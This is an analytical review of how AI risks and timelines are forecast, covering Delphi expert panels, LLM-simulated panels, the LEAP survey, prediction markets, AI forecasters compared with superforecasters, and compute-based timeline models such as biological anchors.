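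For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. In later rounds, experts could revise their answers after seeing charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments from others, and summaries of those comments.

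The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments do no more about AI risks than they do now. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts still put five risks above 10% if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

In FRI's 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, whereas here a $100 billion loss was enough. The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were far lower, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. If each had a 10% chance, that calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

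The main results are averages of the experts' ratings, which can't show how much the three rounds changed anyone's mind. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check. In later rounds, the survey filled in each expert's previous answers, which saved effort but made leaving them unchanged the easiest option. An unchanged answer may therefore reflect conviction or a lack of time.

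At least some experts read others' comments. After seeing others raise similar doubts, one asked whether "harm" meant all the damage done by a biased AI system or only the damage beyond what would have happened without AI. The expert gave the example of a flawed medical test that is still better than no test. The answer could greatly change the estimates for many of the risks, and experts may well have assumed different answers.

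Some of the forecasts could be scored in late 2030, because deaths and financial losses can be counted. But someone would have to decide how much of a loss AI caused, and whether a political change amounted to the collapse of democracy. For now, Saeri and colleagues note that their estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is weak support, because even estimates of 2% and 20% would be that close.

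### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's work on biological risk is more informative because some of the outcomes are already known. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers.

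Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, FRI and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them.

The two probabilities limit how likely a consistent forecaster could have thought this was. If the risk with the capability is 1.5%, then a 20% chance of having the capability contributes

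0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%

which is already the whole of the overall risk. So someone who gave both median answers could not have given the capability more than a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026. Once it arrived, their estimate should have risen fivefold.

Forecasters don't seem to have reacted this way. Some months after the o3 result, FRI asked another panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that either the first panel overstated how much the test result would change people's minds or the second panel didn't consider the test very important.

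The second panel also predicted the results of an experiment, so it is one of the few expert panels on AI risk whose forecasts can be scored. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the exercise in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn basic laboratory work. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use language models as well. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

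| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual results are imprecise because they correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. Even so, the true success rate with language models was probably below about 13%, so all the medians in the second column were too high. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off. The same order appeared in more than 75% of the resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the forecasts, so superforecasters were probably better at this, though it's not certain.

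Experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test of laboratory knowledge in one study, and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a real laboratory in the other. The same gap between tests and practice divided SaferAI's two groups. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and stronger models may help more. The forecasters expected the success rate with language models to rise only slowly, to 11% by 2030.

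Three months after the first survey, FRI showed the panel the trial's results and other members' forecasts, and 65 of the 77 people answered again. The median risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. Forecasts of how future trials would affect the risk also moved much closer together. These changes may reflect both learning from the trial and conformity, but we can't separate the two because FRI showed the panel the results and the forecasts at the same time.

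What happens in 2028 is unlikely to show whether the lower estimate was better. If no such outbreak happens, lowering an estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% will have improved a forecaster's logarithmic score by only 0.001. Another elicitation, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, concerns a larger probability and a closer date. Its respondents roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance that a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if a certain AI capability became widely available. But one year's outcome can't show whether tripling the estimate was right.

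### Panels of simulated experts

Good experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so several teams have tried language models instead. SaferAI's human panel had time to assess only one of the nine kinds of cyberattack in the later study, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They used the simulated experts' estimates for all nine.

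On the attack that both panels considered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined each panel's estimates, the increase in total damage from AI was much larger for the human panel than for the simulated one, in some cases over ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would be less dangerous, even though they had been told it could do everything the weaker one could.

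The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did. This agreement may be genuine, or it may arise because all five were the same model with the same knowledge. Murray and colleagues tried a second round of estimates, but it did not significantly change their quality, so they used only one round. Schneider and Schramm likewise found no benefit when copies of a single model deliberated.

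In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated expert panels on questions with known answers. They took tables of AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked five simulated experts to estimate it. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the average error on each benchmark was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other systems' average score. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the estimates no longer tracked the true scores on two of the three benchmarks. This suggests that the panels' accuracy depended largely on the models' existing information about which AI systems were strong.

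The simulated experts also gave plausible ranges that were too narrow to rely on. The true score fell within them only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The panels answered each question only once in this test, so it did not measure whether revising estimates makes them more accurate. Filling in a missing benchmark score is also much easier than estimating the damage from future cyberattacks. For the damage estimates, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare simulated panels with human panels, which may themselves be wrong.

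The simulated panel's ransomware estimates differed systematically from the human panel's, and the written reasons showed that the question didn't make clear what the experts should take as given. After the researchers clarified the wording and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent. Repeating a question takes little effort with a simulated panel, whereas a human panel would have to meet again.

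### Whether Delphi manufactures consensus

Critics argue that Delphi can make experts appear to agree when they don't. Seeing the group's answer several times gives people a reason to move towards it, even if they have learned nothing new. The organisers may then decide for themselves what counts as consensus. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, on medical Delphi studies, cites a review in which most of the studies had no formal criterion for consensus, yet most still reported reaching it.

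The procedure can also favour agreement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a panel of language models forecast events in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the forecasts fell below 10 percentage points. Forecasts of 1%, 1% and 15% would count as agreement under that rule. The final average also gave more weight to models whose forecasts varied less between rounds, so a model that changed its forecast in response to a good argument would count for less than one that didn't.

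Saeri and colleagues set a stricter rule for their ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. They counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most were exactly on the median. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The rule may have contributed to this difference. If the median is 5, at least half the experts must have chosen it, so the requirement that most answers match the median is nearly met automatically. The 90% requirement, however, is easier to meet in the middle of the scale, where three possible answers are within one point of the median, than at the end, where only two are.

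A study can also avoid a numerical threshold. *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* had experts name and then rank the opportunities and risks of AI, and stopped after two rounds because nobody objected to the results. A lack of objections is a much weaker form of agreement than experts choosing the same ranking themselves.

Defenders reply that the useful results are the reasons experts give and the spread of estimates that remains after they have cleared up misunderstandings, and that agreement was never the main purpose. SaferAI told its experts that they didn't need to reach consensus. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining differences as "disagreements the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves". They set no consensus rule for the probabilities of catastrophe and published the full distributions.

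This is a good defence of studies that publish individual estimates and reasons, as SaferAI's workshop did. Without the individual estimates, readers would have seen an average of 58% on the hardest puzzle and not known that the experts were split between about 72% and 38%. The defence is poor for studies that publish only a final median, because readers can't tell whether participants learned something or simply moved towards the group.

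None of these studies scored human experts' forecasts before and after a Delphi discussion, so there is no direct evidence that the later rounds made forecasts about AI risk more accurate. Researchers can still use the experts' reasons to decide what to measure next. Murray and colleagues concluded from the disagreement between their groups that more hacking puzzles wouldn't settle the matter, and recommended experiments that measure how much AI helps people with real tasks. Active Site's trial measured this for laboratory work, and its results surprised most of the experts.

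## Panels, surveys and AI forecasters that work without debate

Most forecasts about AI come from people who answer a survey or trade on a market without ever discussing their forecasts with each other. Someone else then combines the results. These forecasts show how much opinions change, and how accurate they are, without organised debate.

### A panel that answers every month

FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and FRI puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme, such as robotics, security or the economy. Panelists give probabilities or a range of dates and explain their reasoning in writing, but they don't debate.

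In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, FRI repeated its first-wave question about AI's impact by 2040. The ten-level scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, has credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table gives the average level people expected.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
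| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters cover the 264 who answered both times, so people joining or leaving the panel can't explain the change. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that about a quarter of participants changed their answers by more than one level, with 15% going up and 11% going down. The rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

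Some of this movement must be noise, because few people give exactly the same answer nine months apart. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, these percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The average change would then have a standard error of about 0.12 for 60 people and 0.07 for 150. The rises of 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts are probably too large to be noise.

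The averages don't show how uncertain most panelists are. In spring 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters most often considered level 7 the most likely in the first wave, but level 8 by the eighth. Such a change can result from small shifts in opinion, because someone who gives level 7 a 34% chance and level 8 a 33% chance has to adjust those numbers only slightly to switch.

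### Events and debate

We would expect shared news to move everyone's forecasts in the same direction, with the people it surprises most moving furthest, whereas if two groups persuade each other, one should move up and the other down. In LEAP, experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts, and superforecasters, who had started lower, moved further. In the 2022 tournament, both groups lowered their forecasts of extinction risk, and the experts, who had started higher, moved further. So even the tournament's small convergence looks more like a reaction to shared news than mutual persuasion.

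Superforecasters and experts have also come closer on timelines. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the median expert. In LEAP's eighth wave, the superforecasters' median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. On these questions superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts, though the definitions and many of the people differ between the two studies.

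However, the public hardly changed its answer over the same nine months, so the gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 levels. The most likely reason is that superforecasters and experts follow AI closely and most people don't.

LEAP also can't show that debate is useless, because between waves panelists could talk to colleagues and read FRI's published reports on the panel's views. And the events of 2025 and 2026 mostly demonstrated AI's capabilities, which bear directly on its impact by 2040 but much less on whether it will kill everyone.

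### Estimates of risk in mid-2026

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked about catastrophes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two suppositions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

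| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% is not the experts' overall forecast, because it supposes rapid progress. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would have an overall risk by 2100 of

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe of the same size at 12%, without assuming anything about progress. LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields, whereas the tournament's experts had volunteered for a project on existential risk, and many had links to effective altruism. Because of these differences, the lower LEAP figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

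The figures also don't show that rapid progress by itself multiplies the risk by five. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates the general problem with elections. The economy may well be bad the year after an opposition party wins, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped the party win. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have fierce competition and weak regulation, which could raise the risk too. FRI says only that the comparison can "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

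FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the experts' median for 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone, which leaves about 5% for everything else. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. With a 2% risk from AI, that implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. This is rough arithmetic with medians, but it suggests that the experts either expect AI to have little effect on other dangers or count any disaster that AI makes worse as an AI disaster.

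Some of the panel's forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

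Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked every year. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The table compares the experts' median forecasts with what losses would be if that growth continued.

| Reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
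| Experts, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| 27% growth every year | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

The experts expect smaller losses by 2031 than the trend implies, even if AI progress is rapid. Their forecast deserves some suspicion, because individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that extended the existing trend. Still, the experts may be right that growth will slow, as rapid growth often does.

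### The AI Digest survey

Forecasts for 2025 can already be scored. AI Digest's survey was open to anyone, and most of its 421 participants heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

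| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
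| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, though some had help from the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best scores on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-Bench Verified to 72% around the time of the survey. Even so, a forecaster who knew about o3 and assumed no further progress would have underestimated the final FrontierMath score by 17 points.

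Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some had considered the puzzles hard but hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because hacking skill would attract unwelcome attention.

The revenue forecasts were further off. Epoch AI considers whether respondents confused an annualized revenue rate with the revenue earned during the year, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly made that mistake. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which closes only about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from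 underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold and many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The forecasters did worse here than on most benchmarks, but three ratings by one company are too few to judge their skill.

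Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse at predicting real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of forecasts of catastrophe, for which there is hardly any trend to extrapolate.

### Who underestimated AI

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have been sensible to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

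| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task completed with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
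| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI Digest's volunteers forecast FrontierMath scores better than the LEAP panel, whose members were chosen for their expertise or forecasting record. The volunteers, many of them young enthusiasts, expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Several months after that forecast, most LEAP panelists expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026.

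The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

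The accuracy of this forecast depends on the probability the researchers gave to 2026, which can't be worked out from the 28-year gap between that date and their median. Someone whose median is 2054 might have given 2026 a 2% chance or a 15% chance, and the first forecast is much worse than the second. Surveys of this kind are also very sensitive to wording, and two descriptions of similar milestones have produced median dates decades apart. The safer conclusion is that most of these researchers thought such an early solution was unlikely.

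Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected benchmark scores in a straight line when they were growing exponentially. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points per period gives 10% after three more periods, but doubling gives 32%.

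The forecasts that were too low mostly concerned what AI systems can do and how much money AI companies earn. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now. Some forecasts were too high. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern, and the specialists in the laboratory trial overestimated how much AI would help novices. The scenario *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive forecast, also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%.

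### Why these scores need caution

Participants in all these exercises chose to take part, which can bias a comparison in either direction but sometimes makes a result more convincing. AI Digest's respondents expected unusually fast progress and still forecast barely half the actual revenue, so self-selection can't explain that error. It may well explain their success on FrontierMath, since people who expect fast progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast.

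The outcomes are also less independent than they appear. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its analysis tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. If forecasting errors on any two of them had a correlation of 0.6, the five would provide about as much information as one and a half independent questions. A sixth benchmark would add little. Forecasts of revenue, laws or accidents would add more, because someone who correctly predicts what AI can do may still be wrong about these.

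Todd's ranking has the same weakness. It covers one period of unusually fast progress, when forecasters who habitually expect rapid change would have done better than the rest. In the 2022 tournament, expecting fast change helped the experts on AI and hurt them on climate technology. To know whether AI experts or company leaders have better judgement or just habitually expect fast progress, we would need their forecasts from a period when AI progressed more slowly than people expected. Todd also compared groups that often answered different questions at different times, so the order of the groups is less certain than the direction of their errors.

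### A million crowd forecasts

Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University had enough outcomes to work with in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. On the first three, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a 70% chance. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities directly. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

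Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concludes that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in part in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, adds the caveat that platforms systematically overestimated or underestimated events in some important areas.

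The direction of the bias depended on the subject. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news article on the study, reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. Such errors can cancel out. If technology events forecast at 30% happen 20% of the time, and an equal number of election events forecast at 30% happen 40% of the time, the combined set looks perfectly calibrated.

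Le (2026) analyzed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* and found that calibration varied with the subject and the time left before the outcome. Readers can therefore learn little from an overall calibration result about how far to trust a market's forecasts on AI several years ahead.

The finding that the platforms overestimated technology events may be compatible with Todd's that other forecasters underestimated AI, because "technology" covers much more than AI's abilities. Many technology questions may be about whether a company will release a product by a deadline, and companies often miss deadlines. Forecasters could easily overestimate how many products will launch on time while underestimating what those products can do. If so, lowering every technology forecast to correct for the bias would have made forecasts of AI benchmarks worse.

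Gilead and colleagues also found good calibration after only the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts then became more accurate mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen, which fits the view that news accounts for most of the improvement. Traders in these crowds see the current price and can change their forecasts in response, so the result supports combining many people's forecasts without a formal debate, but it doesn't support keeping forecasters unaware of each other.

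### AI forecasters against humans

AI systems can now forecast many short-run questions about as accurately as the best humans. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the two groups on the institute's own benchmark. Half the questions come from regular data series, such as share prices or numbers of armed clashes, and half from forecasting platforms. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and gives the final probability.

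FRI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi (p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few outcomes can miss a real difference. FRI says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

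Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams beat individuals, so ForecastBench probably understates what a good team can do. But the teams' advantage was smallest when a question had just opened, and ForecastBench's humans forecast only once, so discussion alone might have improved their scores only modestly.

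A different objection concerns market prices. ForecastBench showed forecasters the current price for each question from a forecasting platform, and Good Judgment notes that one older model, GPT-4.5, had almost copied it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, works out how many points a forecaster could get by copying the price. On ForecastBench the score is

100 × (1 − √B)

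where B is a Brier score adjusted for how hard the questions were. Always answering 50% gives about 50 points, and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

| Forecaster, on questions from forecasting platforms | Score |
|---|---|
| FRI's standard AI models without the market price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in July 2024 (median forecast) | 75.6 |
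| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the forecasts from FRI's standard models contained almost no useful information, and even with it they were less accurate than the price itself. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market. Only Cassi and the superforecasters looked clearly more accurate, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. Dominus argues that this correction is too strict for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

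The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison with Cassi is fair in that respect. The weakness matters more for AI forecasts about AI risk, where there is often no active market. An AI system might match superforecasters when it can start from a good crowd forecast but do much worse without one.

Metaculus answers part of Good Judgment's objection by having professional forecasters and AI systems compete on new questions every season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935). A point is 0.01 units on the logarithmic score, so the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 0.3% more probability in relative terms.

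| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer difference of 0.26 points is imprecise. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a six-point lead for the AI team to a six-point lead for the professionals. But a professional lead as large as the 20 points of mid-2025 now looks very unlikely. Good Judgment's remark in July that professionals had won every season "by a large margin" is out of date.

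The best individual humans still forecast better than the best AI systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the summer tournament, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The combined forecast of all 274 AI systems scored about 12 points worse than the professionals, so combining forecasts did not make up for including many weak ones.

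These comparisons are more reliable than tests on questions whose answers are already public, because an AI system may have seen those answers in its training data or find them while searching. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, warns that most claims of AI matching the best humans came from such tests and had not held up reliably on live questions. de Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*) had argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but changed his mind a year later, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in another live Metaculus competition. He works with a company that makes one of those systems.

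### AI forecasters on AI

AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem within months, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because forecasts made with methods that work elsewhere have underestimated its progress every year, though some of the specialists he spoke to don't agree that there is a problem.

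Human and AI forecasters probably make this error for similar reasons. Both look for similar past events, and a field that is speeding up has few good precedents. AI systems also learn from what people have written and often consult human forecasts. Their agreement with superforecasters about AI should therefore count for much less than agreement between two independent forecasters.

About a year before Alexander's essay, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a market crash if a certain party wins an election. Specialists told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse at these than top superforecasters. This weakness matters for questions about risk, such as LEAP's questions about catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, which are conditional.

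Researchers usually can't check what would have happened if the condition had been different. FRI is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then compare a system's forecasts with the decision's actual effect. Skill at predicting a game may not carry over to politics or AI, but the experiment could show whether a system can distinguish what a decision causes from what tends to accompany it.

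## Timeline models built on trends and computing power

A timeline model is an explicit model that calculates when AI will reach a milestone from what the milestone requires and how fast AI is approaching it. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how far the date moves. Surveys and markets also collect forecasts, but they record little of the reasoning behind them.

Compute models estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI, and when developers will be able to afford it. Time-horizon models extrapolate the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Most of them add a speed-up from AI doing AI research.

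### From the brain to a date

People have long compared computers with brains to predict AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra published a much more detailed version in 2020, known as biological anchors. It works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much calculation a brain does. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra's comparison implied an AI with about 10¹⁵ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against 10¹¹ for GPT-3.
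2. Convert this into the calculation needed for training, which past machine-learning projects suggest is about H × 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. H is the "horizon", the number of seconds it takes to learn whether an action worked. A horizon of one second gives 10³⁰ operations, and a horizon of one year gives about 3 × 10³⁷.
3. Repeat the exercise with other anchors, such as all the calculation done by animal brains during evolution, and take a weighted average.
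4. Project how much calculation developers will be able to buy, from the price of computing and their willingness to spend. Then adjust for algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result from fewer operations. The adjusted figure is called effective compute.
5. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. Few people now find that plausible, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. Together, her figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

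The forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the amount of computation required. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times as many, and that growth stays constant from 2020. Developers would get there in about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, or about 12 at 10.7-fold. If the true requirement were a hundred times larger, the faster growth rate would make up the difference in under two years. Astral Codex Ten notes that dropping all the anchors except the most plausible one barely changes the result, although critics at the time had mostly attacked the strange ones.

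Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency grew by about 68% a year. She then rounded the rate down, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like this image recognition test. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

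Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, and putting the newer growth figures into it moves its date from 2043 to 2030. That is encouraging for the model's structure, though nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right. It is less encouraging for Cotra's stated uncertainty, because her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the report was overconfident because it treated important growth rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges.

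### The same model with other people's inputs

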